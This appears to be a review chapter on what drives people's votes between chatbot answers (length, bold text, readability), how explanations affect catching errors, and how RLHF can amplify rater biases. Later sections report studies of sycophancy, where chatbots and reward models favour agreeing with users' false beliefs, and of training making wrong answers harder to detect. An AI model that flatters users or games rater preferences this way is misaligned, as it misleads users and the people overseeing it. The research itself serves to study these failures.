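Visitors to Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, ask their own questions, whereas Wen and colleagues chose the tasks for their evaluators. The visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed how the presentation of answers related to 137,293 of these votes. Answers won more often when they were longer, used bold text or had a more varied vocabulary, but standard measures of readability showed no clear link to winning. This fits poorly with the idea that people rate answers more highly because they are easy to read, although nobody varied the answers experimentally.

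The site opened to the public in October 2024. A visitor can vote after the first pair of answers or continue the conversation, and learns the chatbots' names only after voting. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors need no account and receive no payment. Schools and universities use the site widely, and about 32% of prompts concern science or education. People who ask a question often don't know the answer, so these voters may be worse than paid experts at spotting mistakes, though better at judging whether an answer gave them what they wanted.

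### How a ranking can adjust for style

Sites like this one, known as arenas, rank chatbots with a statistical model that uses the votes to give each one a strength score. Developers use the same formula to train reward models. The bigger the gap between two chatbots' scores, the more often the stronger one should win. To adjust for style, researchers also include differences between the two answers in each vote, such as how much longer one is or how many more bold phrases it has. The model then estimates how strongly each difference is associated with winning. If a chatbot uses a lot of bold text, and answers with more bold text tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the model attributes some of that chatbot's wins to the bold text and lowers the chatbot's score.

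LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment, called style control, for Chatbot Arena. The team wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. After they controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered far more than the other three features. LMSYS acknowledged that length might correlate with quality, since working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

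Zilinskas and colleagues added measures of readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. They report each result as a change in win odds per standard deviation. The odds are the number of wins for each loss, and a standard deviation here is roughly the typical size of the gap between two answers on a given feature. For bold text the change is +11.0%. Two evenly matched answers have odds of 1 to 1, so if one of them has a standard deviation more bold text than the other, its odds rise to 1.11 to 1. It then wins

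1.11 ÷ (1.11 + 1) = 52.6%

of the votes.

### Bold text, length and varied words

The table gives the results from a model that includes all thirteen features together, based on the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The last column converts each change into a win rate for an answer that would otherwise win half the time.

| Difference from the rival answer (one standard deviation) | Change in win odds | Share of wins |
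|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Longer | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| More emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| More code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| More list items | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

None of these differences decides many votes. With only the chatbots' identities and the formatting of their answers, the model predicted the winner 63.5% of the time. Adding length and the language measures raised that to 64.2%. These measurements don't capture most of what makes people choose one answer over another.

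The individual estimates also depend on which other features the statistical model includes, because long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists. In the same votes, the estimate for bold text was +20.4%, almost twice the final figure, before the researchers added length and language to the model.

To measure vocabulary, they calculated the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to an answer's length. But the model also included a cruder measure, the share of different words in the whole answer, which had a strongly negative result (−26.3%). The +16.8% therefore applies to answers that score the same on the cruder measure, which makes its size hard to interpret. The direction is more reliable, since three alternative measures gave between +11.7% and +13.3%. Varied wording could win votes because it means less repetition, which is a real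 improvement, or because it includes technical terms that sound knowledgeable, as the confidence explanation predicts. Neither would make a text particularly easy to read.

Extra length was associated with winning mainly when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We'd expect this pattern if short answers leave out things people need, but it could also arise if extra length makes answers seem more thorough and that impression levels off.

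A second arena had similar results. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, but only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they were treating an inconvenience as a sign of quality, which is closer to the confidence explanation than the ease explanation. But the slower answers may simply have been better.

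### Readability made little difference

The ease explanation predicts that, of two otherwise equal answers, the one that is easier to read will win more often. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with three readability formulas, which estimate difficulty mainly from word and sentence length.

| Formula | A higher score means | Change in win odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kandel-Moles reading ease | Easier text | −0.8% (not significant) |
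| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Harder text | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Coleman-Liau | Harder text | +3.4% |

The estimate for Flesch-Kincaid slightly favours easier answers, while those for the other two favour harder ones. None of them would change an evenly matched answer's share of wins by even one percentage point. The only hint of support for the ease explanation is that answers with a larger share of long sentences won slightly less often (−3.6%, significant).

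This agrees with Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which more complex wording did not lower quality scores. The French data are only observational, but they include many more votes and newer chatbots. Neither method showed a strong preference for easier text, which is reassuring because the methods are so different.

Before the researchers accounted for which chatbot wrote each answer, an increase of one standard deviation in average sentence length went with 23.7% higher odds of winning. Afterwards, the figure was 2.3% and not statistically significant. People seem to have preferred chatbots that happened to write longer sentences, rather than the long sentences themselves.

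The readability result is tentative because the three formulas overlap with one another and with the two measures of sentence length. A regression divides any shared effect among them, so each could look negligible even if ease of reading mattered somewhat overall. A large hidden effect is unlikely, because all the language measures together, including vocabulary, improved the model's predictions by only half a percentage point. Testing the five measures as a group would be more informative.

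Second, the formulas are only a rough measure of how easy a text feels. They don't account for the order of ideas or the reader's knowledge of the subject, and only Kandel-Moles was designed for French. A measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model might come closer to what psychologists mean by processing fluency. Zilinskas and colleagues did not calculate one for this dataset, but in an earlier version of the data, such a measure added nothing beyond length and readability.

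### Finding a text clear is not the same as preferring it

A vote also combines several judgements that a survey can separate. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues showed 99 people pairs of articles explaining why a COVID-19 claim was false. In each pair, a professional fact-checker had written one article and a language model had written the other, at a similar length. Participants compared the articles on clarity, persuasiveness and whether they gave all the necessary information. On each question, about 62% of the 495 responses favoured the model's article.

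Each additional unit of Flesch-Kincaid difficulty cut a model article's odds of a better clarity rating by 34%. The odds fell by 31% for completeness and 25% for persuasiveness, but neither of these reductions was significant. Because the three figures are similar, the study is only weak evidence that ease makes people call a text clear without making them think it is better in other ways, an interpretation that would fit the French result.

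The clarity result is itself fragile. The regression included a second formula, the Automated Readability Index, which also estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences. Its estimate pointed the other way, with each unit of difficulty multiplying the odds of a better clarity rating by 1.414, though this was not significant. An article that is harder by one formula will usually be harder by the other. If it were one unit harder on both, its odds would change by a factor of

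0.658 × 1.414 = 0.93

or a reduction of only 7%, assuming that the two units are comparable.

The same study gives a better reason to distrust the formulas. Across all the articles, the models' writing scored as harder to read than the fact-checkers', yet most participants found the model's article clearer. In their comments, they praised articles that got to the main point early, left out unnecessary detail and used everyday terms. The formulas don't measure the first two. People may therefore respond to a kind of ease that neither study measured well.

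The models' articles also expressed less certainty than the fact-checkers', and certainty had no significant effect on any of the three ratings. This is weak evidence against the confidence explanation, at least for articles whose tone readers described as calm and professional. Zhou and colleagues did not check the articles' accuracy, so we can't tell whether readers were wrong to prefer the models' writing.

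### Bold text matters less in longer conversations

Layout can also make an answer easier to use. A meta-analysis of 103 studies by Schneider and colleagues (2018), which Zilinskas and colleagues cite, found that headings, emphasis and similar signals reduced the cognitive load learners reported and improved what they remembered and could apply. Bold text may lower what cognitive load theory calls extraneous load by showing readers where to look. So a form of the ease explanation could still be right, if people reward easy navigation more than simple sentences. But if these signals help people learn, preferring them is not necessarily an error.

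The link between bold text and winning was much weaker when the user had written two or more messages before voting, as in about 11% of votes. In the model with all the features, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one message but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. For evenly matched answers, those odds correspond to winning 53.7% and 50.8% of the time. For headers, the increase in odds fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The links between winning and both length and vocabulary changed less, and those changes were not significant.

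Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues matter most when voters have little other information. After several messages, a voter has also seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections. If this explanation is right, designers of rating tasks could reduce the effect of formatting by giving raters more experience with each chatbot. However, voters chose whether to continue. They may have continued because the task was harder or the first answers were poor, and those votes might have depended less on formatting anyway.

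The researchers added up the bold phrases in all of a chatbot's messages before the vote, which could also explain part of the drop. Ten extra bold phrases are more noticeable in one answer than spread over four, so the same reaction to dense formatting would look weaker in a long conversation. The smaller change for length, which they added up the same way, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

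### Bias or better answers?

The votes fit two explanations. If polished formatting sways people whatever the answer contains, style control removes a bias. But if good structure is part of a good answer, style control penalises chatbots for writing well.

Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects that the researchers examined separately, from politics to cooking. This could be because voters generally like how it looks, or because it helps them find things in most subjects. Translation is a better test, because emphasis has no obvious use there. If bold text won votes just by catching the eye, it should still have helped in translation, but the estimate was negative (−11.8%). This slightly favours the real-quality explanation. However, there were only 2,451 translation votes, the uncertainty interval included zero, and the researchers had sorted the tasks with an untested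 set of keywords.

Comparisons with independent tests of ability could help decide between the readings. If formatting and length mainly distort votes, adjusting for them should bring the ranking closer to those tests, but it had the opposite effect. Across 38 chatbots, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation fell to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.635 after adjusting for all thirteen features. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with six narrower tests, including ones for mathematics, science and coding.

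None of the reductions from the formatting adjustment was statistically clear, and some comparisons included as few as ten chatbots. The tests also measure abilities that may have little to do with whether an everyday answer is accurate or useful. These results therefore don't show that the adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support the claim that it reveals which chatbots are more capable.

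The adjustment can still change a chatbot's rank a lot. On Compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, switching on style control raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, mostly because they already expected GPT-5.3 to do well. Neither chatbot was in the comparison with Epoch's index, so it can't show whether these two moves were improvements.

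Compar:IA shows the adjusted ranking by default. Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. It has also experimented with controls for emoji and tone, after very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. The right adjustment seems to depend on the task. Arena made the unadjusted search ranking the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions, which is sensible when nobody knows how much of the difference is bias.

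Neither version can show whether people overlooked mistakes, because the votes don't record whether an answer was correct. Bold text's 52.6% share wouldn't reduce accuracy for users if bold text won only when both answers were right, but it would be a serious problem for training if bold text made people choose false answers over true ones. The data also don't record how people read the answers, so a vote after a glance looks the same as one after careful checking.

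Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content fixed, and recording how long people look at each part of an answer. This experiment would show whether formatting itself changes votes. To find out whether it also hides errors, the experimenters would need to include answers with known mistakes and ask about correctness separately.

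## Explanations that accompany wrong answers

Experiments that use answers already known to be right or wrong can show whether people overlook mistakes, which the votes on Compar:IA cannot. Several have varied the explanation (the working or supporting detail) that chatbots usually give with an answer. A good explanation should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but so far there is better evidence that explanations help people accept right answers.

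### Why plain accuracy misleads

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. Counting how often readers judge correctly is a misleading measure of this when most answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A careless rater who accepts every answer judges correctly 90% of the time. A careful rater who accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones judges correctly 80% of the time, despite catching eight mistakes that the careless rater missed.

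Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then measure raters' accuracy with the explanation in each group and average the four figures. The table shows this calculation for the two imaginary raters, using a third rater's verdicts without explanations to sort the answers.

| Case | Careless rater's accuracy | Careful rater's accuracy |
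|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted without the explanation | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong answer, rejected without the explanation | 0% | 80% |
| Right answer, rejected without the explanation | 100% | 80% |
| Right answer, accepted without the explanation | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced score | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Someone who guesses also scores 0.50, and so does someone who never changes a verdict after reading the explanation. But a score above 0.50 doesn't prove that the explanation helped. A rater with an independent 80% chance of judging any answer correctly each time they see it will score 0.80 even with a useless explanation, because they get most of their earlier mistakes right on the second attempt. The score is more informative for comparing two explanations of the same answer.

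### Students did no better with explanations

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 competition-level maths problems, half of them with wrong answers. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with the chatbot's explanation. They had up to four minutes per answer, could not use paper or a calculator, and earned more for accuracy.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Those percentages correspond to 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152, a difference of four. The experiment gives no sign that explanations helped these students, but it doesn't show that they did harm. The students had passed a test on spotting errors in similar solutions, so many could probably work out the answers without help.

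Explanations made weaker raters much more accurate. When three AI models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged the same answers without reasoning first, their accuracy was 55.0% when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the explanation.

These AI models stand in for people in all of Zhu and colleagues' other experiments. The models' verdicts agreed with the students' at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, although most researchers would call it moderate. It may be enough to show roughly which errors are hard to catch. The models are much less useful for testing the ease explanation, because a language model doesn't have a person's working memory and there is no reason to expect it to find the same sentences easy.

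### Does preference training hide mistakes?

If raters reward fluent text, training on their preferences might make wrong answers harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Developers had first trained both models to imitate good answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The table shows how accurately the AI raters judged the hardest class of wrong answers, which they had accepted when the answers came without an explanation.

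| Model and test | Before preference training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, grade-school maths | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Tulu, competition maths | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.606 |
| Tulu, general knowledge | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.320 |
| Tulu, harder general knowledge | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
| OLMo2, grade-school maths | 0.612 | 0.574 | 0.541 |
| OLMo2, competition maths | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.710 |
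| OLMo2, general knowledge | 0.415 | 0.402 | 0.479 |
| OLMo2, harder general knowledge | 0.580 | 0.510 | 0.581 |

Zhu and colleagues highlight the largest fall, from 0.717 to 0.602. They suggest that preference training made every explanation more fluent, so the wrong ones lost the flaws that had made them easier to spot. This is what the worry about human feedback predicts, but they did not measure fluency, and the fall may have a simpler cause. Over the same stage of training, the share of Tulu's answers on this test that were wrong fell from 34% to 18%. The remaining mistakes were probably on harder questions, where errors are harder to catch however fluent the explanation is. Sorting answers by the raters' first verdicts only partly corrects for this.

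The scores also vary a lot for a single model. The final version of Tulu scores 0.656 in this comparison, but 0.506 and 0.424 in two other analyses of the same test in the same paper. A fall of 0.115 is hard to interpret when the same model's score can differ by twice that much. And by the end of training, the raters did worse than before only on the maths tests, in one case by a negligible amount, and did at least as well on the knowledge tests.

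The same problem affects the comparison between weak and strong models. On grade-school maths, the AI raters caught 46.9% of OLMo2's hardest wrong answers but only 7.3% of those from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model that was right 95.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's few mistakes are probably subtle, so the gap doesn't show that its explanations are more deceptive. People rating a strong model still have to find those mistakes.

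### New wording and new information

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model rewrite explanations in three styles without changing the answers. The styles were numbered steps, formal prose, and a shorter version without repetition. On grade-school maths, every style lowered the balanced score of all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the other tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.017 to a gain of 0.043, with no consistent pattern.

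The shorter version did worst on grade-school maths. With it, the AI raters missed more of the hardest wrong answers and also rejected more of the right answers they had doubted at first. It seems more likely that the rewriting dropped something they needed, despite instructions to keep every step, than that simpler text made them readier to agree. If simpler text had that effect, they should have accepted more answers of both kinds.

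Adding information worked better. For maths, a model compared each answer with alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote the explanation to point out likely errors and doubtful steps. This raised every model's balanced score on both maths tests by 0.024 to 0.083. The method did not work reliably on factual questions, so for those Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim. The rewriting model then inserted a note beside any claim that Claude judged false or couldn't verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

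Raters do better when a stronger model finds the mistakes for them, but the gains are smaller than one might hope. For one model's answers to general-knowledge questions, the AI raters caught 29.3% of the hardest wrong answers before seeing the stronger model's notes and 50.9% afterwards.

Making explanations sound less sure added very little. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the answers a model was least confident in to express doubt, the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging every answer usually worked at least as well as hedging selectively. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task with human participants, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty also did not improve decisions.

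Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had more success with this approach. People who read a chatbot's default explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is compatible with the earlier one if the models in the two studies differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

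Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Longer text usually takes more effort to read, so this finding fits the ease explanation less well than the confidence explanation, in which people take length as a sign of knowledge.

### When readers can't check the answer

Explanations might matter most to people who can't work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each one they judged correctly. The five groups of 25 people differed in what accompanied the answer.

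| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

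Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning are "persuasive but not informative". One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. If these differences are real, both kinds of text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because it is harder to write a sound argument for a false answer.

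People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, so showing both is a promising idea for rating screens. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a fall of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying for human feedback. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides and 56.5% for the full reasoning. A developer who collected only ratings of helpfulness would therefore have chosen the one-sided argument, even though people who saw it judged slightly less accurately than either of the other groups. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

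Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered objective questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Each also made people more confident and raised their ratings of the justification, even though only sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues deliberately used difficult questions, so participants probably had little knowledge to check an explanation against. The effect might be weaker among raters who know the subject.

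Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed in other ways too. But a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can spot without knowing the subject. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, which could make the mistakes harder for readers to notice.

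### Well-written agreement with a false belief

Concern about convincing wrong answers predates most of these experiments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

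Crowdworkers choosing between a true and a false explanation usually preferred the true one, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. Flattery probably doesn't explain why they sometimes preferred the false one, because the crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the false belief.

Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing reply and used a reward model to select the best, so the crowdworkers saw more persuasive falsehoods than they would in ordinary rating. They still mostly chose the truthful reply. The experiment shows that good writing can lead people to prefer a false answer, but not how often this happens with normal chatbot output.

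The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When the truthful reply was a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", the reward model rated the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time. When the truthful reply included an explanation, the reward model usually rated it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. So an explanation can make a true reply more convincing, as well as a false one.

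### Clear formats can expose errors

If easy text were harmful in itself, people should miss more mistakes in the formats they find easiest to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. The test is fairly direct because they also asked participants how easy each format was to understand. The table gives three of the formats.

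| Format | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 4.12 | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 3.62 | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 3.28 | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Participants located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms in the format they found easiest, which is the opposite of what the underload account predicts. But ease did not reliably predict performance, since participants also located 90.5% of the errors in the second-hardest of the six formats. The numbers are small. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match 2 and 5 mistakes out of 26, and the most popular format led by only two votes. Participants also rated ease on a different problem from the one in which they looked for errors.

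In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for clear presentation. They randomly assigned 125 students to see solutions to grade-school maths problems as plain text or in one of three interactive formats, with no time limit. The interactive formats all showed the problem beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour.

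| Format | Verdicts that were correct | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have been correct 90% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. That student would get only 0.50 on Zhu and colleagues' balanced score. The faulty-step figures are better evidence, because a student can't locate a mistake just by being suspicious. Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error and casts some doubt on the statistics. The separate comparisons with plain text also favour the interactive formats on both measures of accuracy.

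These students rated the diagram highest for understanding and for spotting errors, and it gave the best results, so their ratings were a good guide here. The interactive formats may have worked by making checking easier rather than by making the text more pleasant to read. A student could compare a number in the solution with the same number in the problem and didn't have to search for it. This may also be why Zhu and colleagues' new styles did little for AI raters, which saw only reworded text.

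How sure a chatbot sounds may matter more than how it reveals its reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a fact-checking experiment, statements of certainty increased trust and made people more likely to take the AI's advice, while statements of uncertainty reduced both. How people saw the reasoning, such as after a delay or only on request, had no significant effect.

In the experiments by Lim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, most or all of the planted errors were visible on the screen, as a wrong sum or a step that contradicted the problem. Clear presentation can expose errors like these, but not the one in "Mercury is the hottest planet, because it orbits closest to the Sun", which is already clear and contains no contradiction. That explanation persuades only readers who don't know that Venus's atmosphere makes it hotter, and rewording the sentence won't tell them. For mistakes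 of this kind, missing information is probably a bigger problem than ease of reading, and a persuasive explanation does harm by taking the place of the missing information.

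## What reward models and AI judges learn from biased ratings

Raters who don't know that Venus is the hottest planet may well choose a fluent answer that says it is Mercury. The effect of their choices on a chatbot depends on how the reward model scores the two answers and how strongly training favors high scores. Even a modest preference for fluent text, if raters share it, can determine which answer the chatbot gives. Researchers have found similar biases in reward models and AI judges, though those in reward models don't always come from raters.

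### Why more labels don't help

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference *d* between A's score and B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1.0 higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2.0 higher wins 88%.

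To include the effect of fluency, we can split the score into two parts:

score = quality + fluency bonus

Quality is how highly raters would judge an answer if its style didn't affect them, and the bonus is whatever its fluency adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the Venus answer leads by 1.0 on quality and the Mercury answer leads by 1.4 on the fluency bonus. Venus would win 73% of comparisons on quality alone, but the bonus gives Mercury an overall lead of 0.4, so Mercury wins 60%.

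Because raters share this error, collecting more labels makes the estimate of the lead more precise without removing the error. The estimate is precise to within about 0.4 with 100 comparisons and about 0.04 with 10,000.

We also can't tell from the labels why Mercury leads. The votes would be the same if it were better by 0.4 on quality and earned no bonus. The arithmetic would also be the same if the bonus were for a confident tone, which has more experimental support than ease of reading.

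The majority can change if some raters check the facts. Suppose that a share *c* of raters check and choose wrongly 10% of the time, while everyone else still chooses wrongly 60% of the time. The wrong answer's share of the votes is then

0.1*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*) = 0.6 − 0.5*c*

This falls below half only when more than a fifth of raters check (*c* > 0.2). About two thirds would have to check for the right answer to get the lead of 1.0 that its quality warrants.

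### How training turns a small lead into a large one

In the last step of RLHF, the chatbot should earn as high a score as possible while staying close to the way it wrote before. Developers penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. Training therefore tries to maximise

average score − λ × distance from the original chatbot

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed.

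Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution to this problem. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/λ). (They use β = 1/λ.) If one answer scores *d* higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(*d*/λ).

With λ = 0.1, Mercury's lead of 0.4 multiplies its odds by e^4, or about 55. A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would now say Mercury 98% of the time. With λ = 1, the odds would rise only to about 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot would say Mercury 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. So a weak penalty makes the chatbot's preference much more extreme than the raters'.

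The table combines this with the effect of checking, again for λ = 0.1 and a chatbot that starts out undecided.

| Raters who check | Votes for the wrong answer | How often the trained chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 55% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.2% |

Training amplifies good judgement as readily as bad. When the share of raters who check the answers rises from 10% to 30%, the vote shifts by only ten percentage points towards the correct answer, but the chatbot goes from usually wrong to usually right.

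These figures assume that the reward model fits the votes exactly and that training reaches the mathematical optimum. Real training only approximates both. They also assume that the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training. If it had given the Mercury answer 0.1% of the time before training, it would give it about 5% of the time afterward.

The least realistic assumption is that the chatbot has only two answers to choose from. It could also write "Venus is the hottest planet, because its thick atmosphere traps heat", which is both right and fluent. That answer would score the full 1.0 higher than the Mercury answer on quality, and training would multiply its odds by about 22,000. A bias towards fluency therefore does most harm when the chatbot can't be both right and fluent, either because it lacks the knowledge or because the truth needs awkward qualifications. It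 also does harm when raters can't recognise the right answer, since that answer's lead on quality then shrinks towards zero. This could easily happen with raters like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers about stories.

### Evidence that training amplifies a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. When training pressure is weak, agreement becomes more common if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than answers that correct the user. When pressure is strong, this average difference doesn't reliably predict whether agreement will become more common, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can determine the outcome.

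They also work out when raters' choices would produce such a reward. This depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. In this average, lopsided votes count for much more than close ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and only 5% of the time in a tenth. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.11), so the reward model would favour correction. If fluency works the same way, a few errors that nearly every rater catches could offset many that a slim majority misses.

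To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the false belief on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

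This is good evidence that optimizing harder for a biased reward makes a chatbot worse. It doesn't show that raters caused the bias, because the experiment began with reward models that were already trained. The reward was also higher for corrections on most questions, so optimizing harder would usually have helped.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. Visitors to arenas such as Compar:IA vote on answers to their own questions, so researchers could look for this effect in their votes.

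### Reward models can have biases that raters don't

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models (reward models or chatbots acting as judges) react to superficial features as people do. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or heavier on jargon than the other, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

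The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single rater disagreed with the majority in only 14% to 28% of judgements, depending on the feature, but this rate is lower partly because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

Surprisingly, these raters clearly disliked padding and jargon, while the reward models' scores mildly favored padding and were almost neutral on jargon. Raters chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%.

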